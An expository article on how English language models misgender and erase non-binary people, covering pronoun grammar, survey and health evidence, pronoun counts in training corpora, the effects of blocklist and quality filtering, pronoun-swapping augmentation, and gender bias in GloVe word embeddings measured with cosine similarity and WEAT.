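# How English language models erase and misgender non-binary people

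## What misgendering and erasure mean, and how English marks gender

Language models are programs that write by predicting text a piece at a time. Chatbots, writing assistants and many translation services run on them. When these programs write in English, they sometimes refer to non-binary people, whose gender is not, or not only, man or woman, as men or women, and sometimes leave them out entirely. Researchers call these failures misgendering and erasure.

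*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 640 English texts for testing how models rewrite, includes a short office note about a colleague called Mrs. Thompson. The note reads, "They've been on top of everything." When asked to rewrite it as journalism, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, changed "they" to "she" and wrote that "she has meticulously managed all details". The model left the pronoun unchanged in a quotation from a third person, Jenny, who also calls Thompson "they".

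The note uses the title "Mrs.", which conventionally goes with a woman, but the pronoun "they" throughout. Thompson could be a woman who uses "they" or a non-binary person who has kept a married title. In either case the pronoun is "they", and the model changed it. Whether the change also misgenders Thompson depends on Thompson's gender, which can't be determined from the note.

### The terms

Gender identity is how a person experiences their own gender. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor et al., 2021) distinguishes it from gender expression (clothes, hair, mannerisms) and from sex, which concerns the body. People disagree politically about whether models should adopt this way of talking about gender, but without it nobody could say what counts as an error here.

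Scandurra, Mezza and colleagues (2019), in their review of health research, *Health of Non-binary and Genderqueer People*, define non-binary people as those who do not fall exclusively into the category of man or woman. Many, though not all, call themselves transgender, meaning that their gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. Agender people have no gender, and genderfluid people do not stay with a single one. Some non-binary people are also partly men or women. Among the 19 whom Dev and colleagues surveyed, three ticked "woman" and two ticked "man" on a list that allowed several answers. Treating "non-binary" as a third category alongside man and woman is therefore a mistake, and one respondent in that survey called this a form of erasure in itself. The vocabulary is also Western, and Dev and colleagues point out that it does not accurately describe identities such as the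 Muxes of Oaxaca or the Jogappas of Karnataka.

Misgendering someone means referring to them with a gendered word that does not match their gender identity, by accident or on purpose. People can also be forced to misgender themselves, as when a web form offers a non-binary user only "male" and "female". Gendering is the related act of assigning a person a gender that the text does not state, for instance by calling an unnamed nurse "she". Such a guess may be right, but it allows for only two genders.

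The line between gendering and misgendering is blurred when "they" is involved. Under the scoring rules of Kotek and colleagues, a model commits gendering if it adds a gendered pronoun absent from the original, and misgendering if it switches a gendered word to another gender. Changing "they" to "she" is therefore gendering, yet their paper presents the Thompson rewrite as misgendering. Both labels are defensible, because "they" can mean that the writer has left gender open or that Thompson goes by "they".

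Erasure means leaving non-binary people out of text, data or categories, or recasting them as men or women. Dev and colleagues give the example of Genderify, a service that used a name, email address or username to classify people as male or female, with no other category. They also count hostile stereotypes as erasure, but misrepresentation is a more useful word for these, because non-binary people do appear in the text, surrounded by false, hostile or narrow associations. The two problems can call for different remedies. Adding text about non-binary people would reduce their absence, but it would make the misrepresentation worse if the added text were contemptuous.

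### Where English marks gender

English has almost no gendered adjectives or verb endings. It marks gender in pronouns and in a small set of words whose meaning includes gender: titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs.", kinship words such as "mother" and "husband", and a few job words such as "salesman". First names mark gender only by convention, and the convention is weak for many non-binary people, who often choose names that are also nature words, have unusual spellings or consist of a single letter. "Doctor" and "nurse" have no grammatical gender, but both readers and language models assign them one based on stereotypes.

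Most of these have neutral alternatives, such as the title "Mx." and words like "partner" and "spouse". Dev and colleagues describe their use in written text as recent and sparse. To leave gender out of a longer passage, a writer has to repeat the person's name, restructure the sentences, or use "they".

Third-person pronouns have five grammatical forms. "Xe" and "ze" in the table are neopronouns, newer pronouns that some people use in place of he, she or they.

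| Subject (*__ left*) | Object (*I saw __*) | Possessive before a noun (*__ coat*) | Possessive alone (*it is __*) | Reflexive (*hurt __*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | her | her | hers | herself |
| they | them | their | theirs | themself, themselves |
| xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |
| ze | zir | zir | zirs | zirself |

Spellings of the neopronouns vary, and "ze" is also used with "hir" and "hirs". Some forms have two grammatical roles. "Her", for example, is both object and possessive, so a program that replaces "her" with a form of "they" must first determine whether the sentence needs "them" or "their". "They" takes a plural verb even when it refers to one person ("they write"), whereas "xe" takes a singular verb ("xe writes").

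A text can use a person's correct pronouns and still misgender them with other words. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) read 2,400 model-written passages and found extra gendered words scattered through them. For example, some models called Elizabeth a girl after an opening that gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him/his. A test that counts only pronouns would miss this. Subramonian and colleagues are cautious about calling it misgendering, because whether "girl" misgenders someone depends on the person.

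### Three uses of "they"

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, sorts the uses of "they" by what the word refers to.

Plural "they" refers to a group, as in "The neighbours said they were moving." Generic "they" is grammatically singular but refers to no particular person, as in Hartmann's "any expert worth their salt". Specific singular "they" refers to one identifiable person, as in Hartmann's "Judith Butler defended their stance". People who object to singular "they" as a novelty usually mean the specific use, and generic "they" rarely draws comment in conversation.

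Specific singular "they" has two uses, which Hartmann deliberately groups together. In "our lawyer and their trainees", the speaker may know that the lawyer is a man and not mention it. In the sentence about Butler, "their" is Butler's own pronoun. Because the word is the same in both, a model that rewrote the text with "he" might be right by chance about the lawyer but would be wrong about Butler.

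It can even be hard to tell whether "they" refers to one person or a group. In one of Hartmann's test items, a Reddit commenter is discouraged at seeing "them" post on social media while not answering a personal email. The comment alone could be about a band, an agency or a single person. Only an earlier comment in the thread, about "an artist", shows that the writer meant one person. Plural "they" is by far the most common of the three uses in ordinary text, so a reader or program that always assumed a group would usually be right, but would be wrong about non-binary people nearly every time.

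### Pronouns and gender do not match one to one

Some non-binary people use "he" or "she", and some people who use "they" are not non-binary. Dev and colleagues describe non-binary men who use both "he" and "they", genderfluid people whose pronouns change with their sense of their gender, people who welcome any pronoun and people who prefer none. Pronouns can also depend on the setting. Someone may accept "she" at work, where they are not out, and use "they" everywhere else.

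A model cannot infer a person's gender from their pronoun, or their pronoun from their gender, so the only dependable guide to which pronoun to use is the one given in the text. Using "they" for everybody would not solve the problem. Kotek and colleagues note that a neutral pronoun can itself misgender a person who has asked for "he" or "she", and that this slight is familiar to trans people.

### How many people, and which pronouns

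Estimates of the non-binary population vary widely. The census estimates in *The association between microaggressions and mental health among UK trans people* put all trans people, including non-binary people, at 0.5% of the population of England and Wales and 0.44% of Scotland's. Non-binary people alone are a fraction of that. The Office for National Statistics puts them at 0.26% of 16- to 24-year-olds in the UK. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that about 3% of adults under 30 identify as non-binary, and a 2019 YouGov survey for the French magazine L'Obs found that 14% of people aged 18 to 44 identified as neither male nor female. The surveys asked different questions of different age groups, and people may be reluctant to come out on a census form that one member of a household may fill in for everyone. Real differences between countries are unlikely to account for the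 fifty-fold spread.

*Mental health inequities affecting sexual and gender diverse individuals* reports that 1.2% of 26,889 Massachusetts respondents aged 25 and over identified as non-binary in autumn 2020. Women made up 79% of that sample, so the figure can't serve as an estimate for the state. The safest reading of all these numbers is that non-binary people are a small minority, probably around one adult in a hundred or fewer, and a larger minority among young people.

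There is much less data on pronouns. Of the 19 non-binary people in the survey by Dev and colleagues, 16 used "they", five "she", three "he" and one "xe". This sample is too small to represent a population, and it was limited to people who work with or read about AI. With only one "xe" user, it provides almost no evidence of how common neopronouns are. The finding that some people use more than one set of pronouns is more robust, since six of the 19, nearly a third, did so. For them, a program cannot treat a single pronoun as the only correct one.

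### How a model arrives at a pronoun

A language model learns how to use pronouns from its training text, not from rules that someone writes. In training, the model receives a stretch of text with a piece missing and assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary. A correction step then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the missing piece would get a higher probability next time. After billions of corrections, the probabilities follow the patterns of the training text. If "the nurse said that" mostly continues with "she" in that text, "she" becomes the likely continuation. A pronoun that almost never appears in the text gets a probability close to zero.

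A gap-filling model, such as Google's BERT from 2018, predicts missing text from the words on both sides of it. The models behind today's chatbots continue a text using only the words that came before.

Researchers have built tests on the same two patterns. In a gap test, the input might state that Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs, describe Reise as stoic, and leave a blank at the start of the next sentence. The experimenters try each candidate pronoun in the blank and record which one makes the whole text most probable. In a continuation test, the model writes freely. In an example from Subramonian and colleagues, a small Llama model, made by Meta, received a sentence about an actor named Jaime that included the words "they are known for their roles in film". The model continued with "In 2017, she played the role of the main character". A model that writes freely can also avoid pronouns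 by repeating the name, which it can't do in a gap test, so the same model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### Two kinds of harm, and a survey

Researchers who study bias in software distinguish representational harm, which lies in how a system depicts people, from allocational harm, which lies in what people receive or are denied because of the system. A program that labels someone an object because that person uses the pronoun "it" causes representational harm. A résumé filter that discards an application because it does not recognise the applicant's chosen name as a name causes allocational harm.

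Allocational harm over pronouns can occur without software. Xtra's *Job discrimination against trans and non-binary people is alive and well* reports a University of Toronto experiment in which researchers sent employers applications with identical qualifications and the same gender-neutral names. Résumés listing they/them drew fewer positive replies than those listing he/him, she/her or no pronouns. Software trained on such decisions could copy that pattern.

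Dev and colleagues ran an anonymous, unpaid survey through social media and mailing lists to find out which harms non-binary people expect from language software. The 19 respondents were mostly researchers, software engineers and students. They tried public demonstrations of three tasks: named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text; coreference resolution, which works out which words refer to the same person or thing; and machine translation, using Google Translate. For each task, they said whether they could see or think of cases with an undesirable outcome for non-binary people.

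Sixteen of the 19 said yes for entity recognition, 16 for coreference and 17 for translation. Their examples ranged from insult to serious loss. One respondent imagined a lease automatically filled in with "he" or "she", so that a tenant who uses "they" must sign a false description or go without the flat. Another described a medical exchange in which the translation uses masculine terms for a non-binary patient, so nobody asks about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.

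A plurality of respondents ranked translation worst for both kinds of harm. For representational harm, eight people chose translation, six chose coreference and four chose entity recognition. For allocational harm, seven chose translation, six chose entity recognition and four chose coreference, though one or two different respondents could have reversed that order.

The survey has obvious limits, most of which Dev and colleagues state themselves. All but two respondents were white, none was Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and nearly all came from or lived in North America or Western Europe. Dev and colleagues also asked what could go wrong, and people who know how these systems work can easily think of possible harms, so a yes from 16 of 19 doesn't measure how often harm happens. The answers have remained useful as a list of failures to look for, and later researchers have tested many of them.

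### What repeated misgendering does to people

*Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada* (Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports survey answers from 1,091 non-binary people. Misgendering, which here includes using a wrong name, happened daily to 59% of them and once a year or less to only 11%. Most (58%) said it left them very or quite upset. Only 13% corrected the other person most or all of the time, so people who misgendered them will often not have known.

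People who were misgendered weekly or monthly had somewhat lower anxiety scores than those misgendered daily. The estimated difference was 0.555 points (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 1.062), and the bottom of that range is close to no difference. The result is correlational. Anxious people may notice or remember more incidents, and a hostile workplace could cause both the misgendering and the anxiety. The respondents were volunteers aged 14 and over, and *Health care access among transgender and nonbinary people in Canada, 2019*, which draws on the same survey, describes them as a convenience sample.

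Diary studies give better evidence of cause and effect because they compare a person's bad days with the same person's better ones, which removes steady differences between people. *Daily experiences of minority stress and mental health* (Puckett, Dyar and colleagues, 2023) followed 167 transgender and gender-diverse people for 56 days. When participants experienced more "nonaffirmation" of their gender, a broader category than misgendering, they reported worse mood that day and the next, and more symptoms of anxiety and depression the following week. Because some of these effects came later, it is less likely that participants reported more nonaffirmation merely because their mood was already low. Something else, such as a difficult stay with relatives, could still have caused both.

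*Frequency and mental health consequences of microaggressions* (Doyle, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024), a smaller British diary study, found weaker evidence of harm. Its 39 participants, about three quarters of them non-binary, recorded everyday slights, including wrong pronouns, for ten days. People who reported more slights overall also reported more depression and anxiety and lower self-esteem. Day-by-day comparisons within the same person gave mixed results and showed no sign of an effect on the following day. With only 351 diary entries, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so it weakens the finding of Puckett and colleagues without overturning it. Taken as a whole, the evidence suggests that repeated misgendering probably does some harm, but the size of that harm is uncertain.

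It is harder to say how far this applies to software. Trans PULSE Canada (2022), the project behind the Canadian survey, cautioned in a conference presentation of the data that the impact of misgendering may vary with the person, the place and whether it was intentional. A wrong pronoun in a machine-written summary is unintentional, which may make it less hurtful. But the summary can reach an employer or a doctor before the person it describes can correct it.

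## How training text leaves non-binary people out

A language model learns only from its training text, and non-binary people are largely missing from it. Writers rarely mention them, and many words that look like their pronouns are something else. Developers preparing the text also delete some of the genuine mentions or classify them as "male" or "female".

### How often the pronouns occur

Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the March 2021 English Wikipedia, which contained 4.5 billion tokens (words and other small pieces of text). "He" occurred over 15 million times, "they" 4.9 million and "she" 4.8 million. Among the neopronouns, "ze" occurred 7,400 times, "xe" 4,500 (about once for every 3,300 uses of "he") and "ey" 2,900.

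The real gap is much wider, because hardly any of the neopronouns counted were used as pronouns. Most instances of "xe" referred to an organisation called Xe, and most instances of "ze" were a Polish word. One "ey" in the examples comes from a sentence about Faroese diphthongs, and one "Zir" is part of a place name in an account of fighting in 1916. If, for illustration, one "xe" in ten were a pronoun, the ratio would be 33,000 to 1.

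"They" has a similar problem. Much of its use in Wikipedia is plural, so although it is slightly more common than "she", the count doesn't show that Wikipedia covers people who use "they" about as well as it covers women. When Dev and colleagues needed sentences that used "they" for one particular person, they found too few in Wikipedia and turned to the Non-Binary Wiki, a small specialist site.

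*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023), a study of whether models use the pronouns they are given, counted the same words in three collections of training text. C4 is a filtered copy of part of the web, OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and the Pile mixes web pages with other sources. The counts in the Wikipedia column come from Dev and colleagues.

| Pronoun | Wikipedia | C4 | OpenWebText | The Pile |
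|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | over 15 million | 552.7 million | 15.8 million | 161.9 million |
| she | 4.8 million | 348.0 million | 5.5 million | 68.0 million |
| they | 4.9 million | 769.3 million | 13.5 million | 180.4 million |
| ze | 7,400 | 1.8 million | 3,300 | 177,200 |
| xe | 4,500 | 2.5 million | 2,300 | 133,400 |
| ey | 2,900 | 15.8 million | 63,200 | 2.2 million |
| "he" for each "xe" | 3,300 | 220 | 6,900 | 1,200 |

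C4 has by far the lowest ratio, probably because it contains more false matches rather than more people who use "xe". Hossain and colleagues also counted the neopronoun "co", which occurs 172 million times in C4, half as often as "she". One of the top results was an address in Agate, CO, where "CO" stands for Colorado.

It is also unclear whether the three newer columns count documents or words. The paper's table is labelled as a count of documents, but its text describes a count of words. The C4 figure for "he" is larger than the 365 million documents in the finished version of C4, so at least the C4 numbers can't be counts of documents in that version. Ratios within a column are safer to use than comparisons between columns.

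*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on one of its models, gives the share of English training documents that contain each pronoun. Of the documents with any of the pronouns it tracks, 86% contain a form of "they", 51% a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she". The report classes "they" as "unspecified" and gives no separate figure for neopronouns.

According to the same report, 5.9% of documents contain words that describe gender or sex. Of those documents, half contain "female", 39% "male" and 4.2% "transgender". "Non-binary" is not among the five most common terms, the fifth of which appears in 3.1%. It therefore appears in fewer than 0.2% of all the documents, unless Meta's researchers left it out as ambiguous or duplicated.

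These counts all come from text written before 2024. Non-binary people may well appear more often in newer text, though it also includes more writing by language models. Whatever the trend, words as rare as "xe" was in these collections get poor embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

### Talking about a pronoun without using it

*Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022) searched 127 million lines of Reddit threads from 2010 to 2021 for neopronouns. No list of neopronouns can be complete, so the search covered any word ending in "self" or "selves", such as "xemself". Many matches were not neopronouns, including "non-self", a concept in Buddhist philosophy, and the typing error "tomyself", and even a genuine neopronoun may not refer to anybody.

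The search also found nounself pronouns, which are neopronouns made from ordinary nouns. Many of the discussions containing them were about the pronouns themselves. Some people said they would like to use one, and others refused to acknowledge them. A model can learn from such threads that people argue about neopronouns, but the threads contain few examples of neopronouns used in ordinary descriptions, such as an account of somebody's day at work.

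The smaller datasets used for preference training, the later stage that moves a model towards answers people rate as better, also contain few mentions of non-binary people. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) searched three such datasets for six terms, including "transgender" and "non-binary", and found 1,043 texts in the first, 250 in the second and 12 in the third. One of the texts it prints calls for a ban on transgender athletes. The search did not include the spelling "nonbinary", so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

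### What a word blocklist removes

Developers filter raw web text before training because it contains a lot of spam, pornography and abuse. The filter used for C4, a dataset built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web, was crude. It deleted every document that contained any word on a public blocklist of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

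The list includes "sex", and one occurrence is enough to remove a document. Most introductions to non-binary identity explain how gender differs from sex, so they would be deleted along with pornography.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the documents, cutting the collection from 395 million to 365 million. It had removed 21% of the tokens, because the deleted documents were longer than average.

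They then sorted a random 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

To see which groups lost most, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 sets of identity words and calculated a score called pointwise mutual information for each:

PMI = log [ P(word and deletion) / ( P(word) × P(deletion) ) ]

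The score is zero if documents with the word are deleted at the average rate, and positive if they are deleted more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest, above words for race and ethnicity.

Some of those deletions were intended, but the filter also removed ordinary writing about gay and lesbian life. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

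The evidence for non-binary people is less direct. Dodge and colleagues included "non-binary" and "trans" among their search terms, but the results they discuss are about sexual orientation. It is reasonable to expect a similar loss because the subjects often appear on the same page, but these figures do not measure it.

The blocklist also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Non-binary people who write in the first two may therefore also lose text because of their dialect. Dodge and colleagues advise against using any blocklist to filter web text.

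### Quality filters

Many developers also filter for "quality". They train a program called a classifier to tell pages in a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages, and then drop the pages that look least like the trusted ones. Wikipedia rarely uses "they" for a named person, so a page that does will look slightly less like the trusted pages.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. Some of the quality classifiers worked largely as topic filters. Simpler rules that check features such as length and repetition removed 47% of pages from sites about fashion and women, compared with 19% from sites about law. Lucy and colleagues did not study gender, because few "about" pages state it and guessing would introduce errors.

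*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared toxicity filters with quality filters on the same web pages by counting how many mentions of named people each removed. The toxicity filters removed under 1%. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 11% to 17%, depending on the group of people, and one modelled on OpenWebText removed 33% to 45%. The Wikipedia filter left about 90% of the toxic sentences in place, and the OpenWebText filter left about 69%. Judging by this test, quality filters can remove far more text about a group than toxicity filters do, without giving the group much protection from abuse.

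In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this for non-binary people. They collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang and measured how well small models trained on 25 different mixtures of text could predict them. Every model did worse on sentences with non-binary or drag slang than on those with slang from other queer communities.

For one mixture, the open corpus Dolma, Veloso and colleagues could also run the sentences through the filters its makers had used. The model tended to be worse at predicting slang that got low quality scores, while toxicity scores had no significant relationship to how well it predicted slang. Veloso and colleagues suspect that the quality filter had kept such slang out of the training text. They may be right, but unusual, informal sentences could score low on quality and be hard to predict even without filtering.

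### Did later developers change their methods?

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes first filtering pages by web address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. The word "sex" in the text of a medical page does not count against it at that step, so the page is less likely to be removed. The Dolma dataset was filtered with classifiers trained to recognise hate and sexual content. These can take context into account, though the hate classifier still wrongly flagged 7.8% of the harmless sentences that Veloso and colleagues collected.

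*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on cleaning open training text, notes that blocking pornography also removes some LGBTQ+ text.

Meta did no additional filtering of the Llama 2 data, partly to avoid what *Llama 2* calls "accidental demographic erasure". This also left hostile text in the data, and Meta warns developers not to deploy the model without significant safety tuning. Stricter filtering can reduce the misrepresentation of non-binary people but increase their erasure.

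For many widely used models, nobody outside the company knows how the developer filtered the training text. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent ones rarely describe their filters in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Some, including the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention a filter for harmful text. Open corpora have partly moved away from C4's word list, but there is no good evidence on whether the industry as a whole has done the same.

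### Datasets with two genders

Many datasets label each person's gender, either to train a classifier or to check whether a system treats groups equally. If the only options are "male" and "female", the dataset's builders have to label a non-binary person as one of them or drop the record. Respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues said that non-binary may not be an available label and that non-binary data may be "discarded as 'outliers'". They added that poorly paid annotators may not recognise a non-binary identity.

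Later studies inherit this gap from the datasets they use. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tests how models respond when asked to answer as a member of a particular group. Its writing tasks included personas of men, women and non-binary people, but its survey task included only men and women because the dataset it used, OpinionsQA, has no non-binary category. The survey results therefore can't show how well the models represent non-binary people's opinions.

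Stranisci and Hardmeier's study of whom filters leave out also omits non-binary people. They matched names in web pages to a database of 10.8 million people and reported results for Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. They found that word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women at higher rates than men. Because none of the four groups covers non-binary people, the results don't show how often filters remove them.

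A catch-all gender label can still miss non-binary people. *ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of bias tests, includes roughly 200,000 prompts tagged with identity labels. Of these, 27% are tagged "female", 24% "male", 1.3% "transgender" and 0.7% "other gender". The tags depend on word lists, and the list for "other gender" includes "third-gender", "cross-gender" and "gendering" but not "non-binary", so a prompt about a non-binary person could easily go uncounted.

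### Swapping the pronouns

Developers can create examples that the training text lacks. In counterfactual augmentation, a program copies existing sentences, changes the gendered words in the copies and adds them to the training text. For example, "Maria said she had lost her keys" becomes "Maria said they had lost their keys", and this gives the model an example of "they" used for one named person.

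A program that replaces gendered pronouns with "they" has to change "her" to "them" or "their" depending on its role in the sentence, use a plural verb after "they", and change related words such as "actress". It also needs sentences in which "they" is clearly singular.

*Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) explains why that last condition matters. The paper suggests that models may mishandle singular "they" partly because plural "they" is much more common. If so, adding ambiguous examples would help little. The program therefore finds the word or phrase that the pronoun refers to and makes the swap only if that word or phrase is singular.

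Neopronouns look simpler than singular "they" because they have no plural use. Kotek and colleagues left neopronouns out of their collection because none of its writers used them. Eight LGBTQ+ people who often use neopronouns reviewed the texts and confirmed that search-and-replace could add them. The program would also have to correct the verbs.

The method can also be used on text that has no gender-neutral pronouns for a single person. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) found none in a Dutch corpus of a million tokens. The word "die", which can serve as one, occurred 7,282 times but never in that role, so the researchers inserted the pronouns themselves.

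Adding enough examples is therefore the easy part. Raising "xe" in Wikipedia to 1% of the frequency of "he" would take about 145,000 swaps, which a computer could make easily. Developers have already used large-scale rewriting to train FairBERTa, a model that *ROBBIE* describes, on text in which a neural network had rebalanced mentions of gender, ethnicity and age. Researchers have also fine-tuned models on biographies with swapped pronouns to test whether the models then use "xe" better.

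Swapping the pronouns in a text doesn't change whose life it describes. A thousand biographies of men rewritten with "xe" will not include anyone who comes out, chooses a new name or argues with a registry office over a form, unless the original subject did. If the biographies are of real people, the new versions also misgender them.

Swapping pronouns in training text can teach a model a pronoun's grammar, which would help with errors that come from grammar, but not what non-binary people's lives are like. Nor does it counter hostile descriptions of them elsewhere in the text. Dev and colleagues warn that added data, real or artificial, can also represent non-binary people as a single gender.

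Real accounts are harder to find. Dev and colleagues read entries in the Non-Binary Wiki and found meaningful uses of non-binary pronouns, but most were in short biographies with little variety in sentence structure and a strong Western slant.

Some evidence suggests that even a little real text can help. Veloso and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, further on most of their slang sentences, and its score on a test of anti-queer bias improved for every group. The improvement was limited for non-binary people, whose bias score was still the worst of the nine groups, at 88% compared with 51% overall.

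## How binary gender is built into word embeddings

To calculate with a word such as "nurse", a language model must use the word's embedding, the list of numbers it has learned for that word. If the embedding represents the word poorly, whatever the model computes from it will be poor too.

Much of the research on binary gender in word embeddings concerns older systems such as GloVe, a 2014 method that gives every word one fixed embedding. Today's chatbots don't use GloVe, but its embeddings are easy to inspect, and current models still start by looking up each piece of text in a table of embeddings.

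### From neighbouring words to numbers

GloVe starts by counting how often words occur near each other in a text. Dev and colleagues trained their version on English Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 15 places apart and ignoring any word that occurred fewer than five times.

The program then gives each word a list of random numbers, 50 in this case. It adjusts the lists until multiplying two words' lists number by number and adding the results gives a good prediction of how often the words occur near each other. "Nurse" and "doctor" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so their lists become similar, even if the two words rarely appear in the same sentence.

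Each list can be pictured as an arrow, with the numbers as its coordinates. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom line divides the total by the lengths of the two arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

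Suppose each word has only two numbers, which count how often it occurs near "hospital" and near "ship". "Nurse" might be (8, 1), "doctor" (6, 2) and "captain" (1, 9).

cos(nurse, doctor) = (8×6 + 1×2) / (√65 × √40) = 50 / 51.0 = 0.98

cos(nurse, captain) = (8×1 + 1×9) / (√65 × √82) = 17 / 73.0 = 0.23

In this invented text, "xe" occurs once near "ship" and never near "hospital", so its numbers are (0, 1). Its similarity to "captain" is 9 / √82, or 0.99. This one chance occurrence makes the two words near-synonyms, because dividing by length removes the difference between the ten occurrences behind "captain" and the one behind "xe". GloVe reduces this problem by giving rare pairs less weight, but a word with few examples then stays close to its random starting point, which is no more meaningful.

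### The neighbours of "xe" and "nonbinary"

Dev and colleagues listed the words closest to each pronoun. "Xers" in the table is a possessive form of "xe".

| Word | Five nearest words |
|---|---|
| she | her, woman, herself, hers, life |
| he | his, man, himself, went, him |
| they | their, them, but, while, being |
| ze | ya, gan, zo, lvovic, kan |
| xe | xa, gtx, xf, tl, py |
| xers | yogad, doswelliids, hlx, cannibalize, probactrosaurus |

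In the embeddings, "he" and "she" are near other words for people. "Xe" is near letter codes, which is unsurprising because most of its uses in Wikipedia are the name of an organisation. The nearest words to "xers" include the name of a dinosaur. A program could not tell from these embeddings that "xe" refers to a person.

Words for identities have more sensible neighbours. The ten nearest to "nonbinary" include "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "pansexual", but also "hitchhikers". Dev and colleagues point out that some neighbours are derogatory. "Negrito", which they translate as "little Black", is close to "agender" and "genderfluid", and "fasiq", an Arabic word for someone of corrupt moral character, is also close to "genderfluid". These may be accidents, because rare words end up near other rare words even when their meanings are unrelated. The same lists contain "montserratian", "supercouple"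 and "farmgirl", and "negrito" is also an old ethnographic label for several peoples of Southeast Asia.

The adjectives Dev and colleagues report are more worrying, though they are weaker evidence of hostility in the training text than they first appear. Those nearest to "man" include "good" and "great", and those nearest to "woman" include "good" and "loving". For "transman" they include "dishonest" and "careless", and for "transwoman" "unkind" and "arrogant". All seven appear on a list of 13 positive and 13 negative adjectives that the researchers had prepared, so they are probably the closest of those 26 rather than of the whole vocabulary. Word frequency may also play a part, because embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, and "good" and "great" are much more common than "unkind".

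### Why a similarity of zero is not fairness

Research on gender bias in embeddings has focused on occupations, because "nurse" tends to be closer to "woman" and "engineer" to "man". Dev and colleagues extended the comparison to other words for gender.

| | doctor | nurse | engineer | stylist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.809 | 0.616 | 0.551 | 0.382 |
| woman | 0.791 | 0.746 | 0.409 | 0.455 |
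| transgender | 0.388 | 0.527 | 0.043 | 0.318 |
| nonbinary | 0.037 | 0.129 | −0.243 | 0.015 |
| transman | −0.062 | −0.095 | −0.152 | 0.018 |

The low scores in the "nonbinary" row are weak evidence of fairness, because the word was too rare in GloVe's training text to be connected with jobs, or with much else in ordinary life. "Nonbinary" scores 0.037 with "doctor", while "man" scores 0.809 because "man" and "doctor" appear in similar contexts throughout Wikipedia.

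Chance alone could produce all four "nonbinary" values. In 50 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14. This is only a rough guide because real embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions. Still, all four values fall within two standard deviations of zero, so even the −0.243 for "engineer" is not evidence of an anti-engineering stereotype. Word frequencies are also consistent with this explanation. In the frequencies Dev and colleagues give, "transgender" is about 40 times as common as "nonbinary" in general English, and its similarity to "doctor" is much higher.

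A conventional bias test compares only "man" with "woman". For "doctor", that difference is 0.018, so the test would rate the word as nearly fair, but the difference between "woman" and "nonbinary" is 0.754. If a search engine ranked pages by similarity to "doctor", a page that described its subject as nonbinary could rank below an identical page about a man or a woman. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a bias test for Dutch models, similarly warns that low bias scores may reflect how often the words occur and can't be taken as evidence of fairness without further analysis.

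### The word embedding association test

To measure hostility more systematically, Dev and colleagues used the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues devised in 2017. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that WEAT is based on a psychological test that infers people's biases from their reaction times. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead.

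The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Here X held 16 words such as "he", "woman" and "boy", and Y held 23 such as "they", "xe" and "genderfluid". A held eight pleasant words, including "joy" and "love", and B eight unpleasant ones, including "agony" and "evil". Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

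The score is positive if w is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size, in the form given by *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A d of zero means both lists are equally close to the pleasant words. Dev and colleagues report 0.916, compared with −0.02 for random vectors. If 0.916 is an effect size, the list with "he" and "woman" is about 0.9 standard deviations closer to the pleasant words than the other list.

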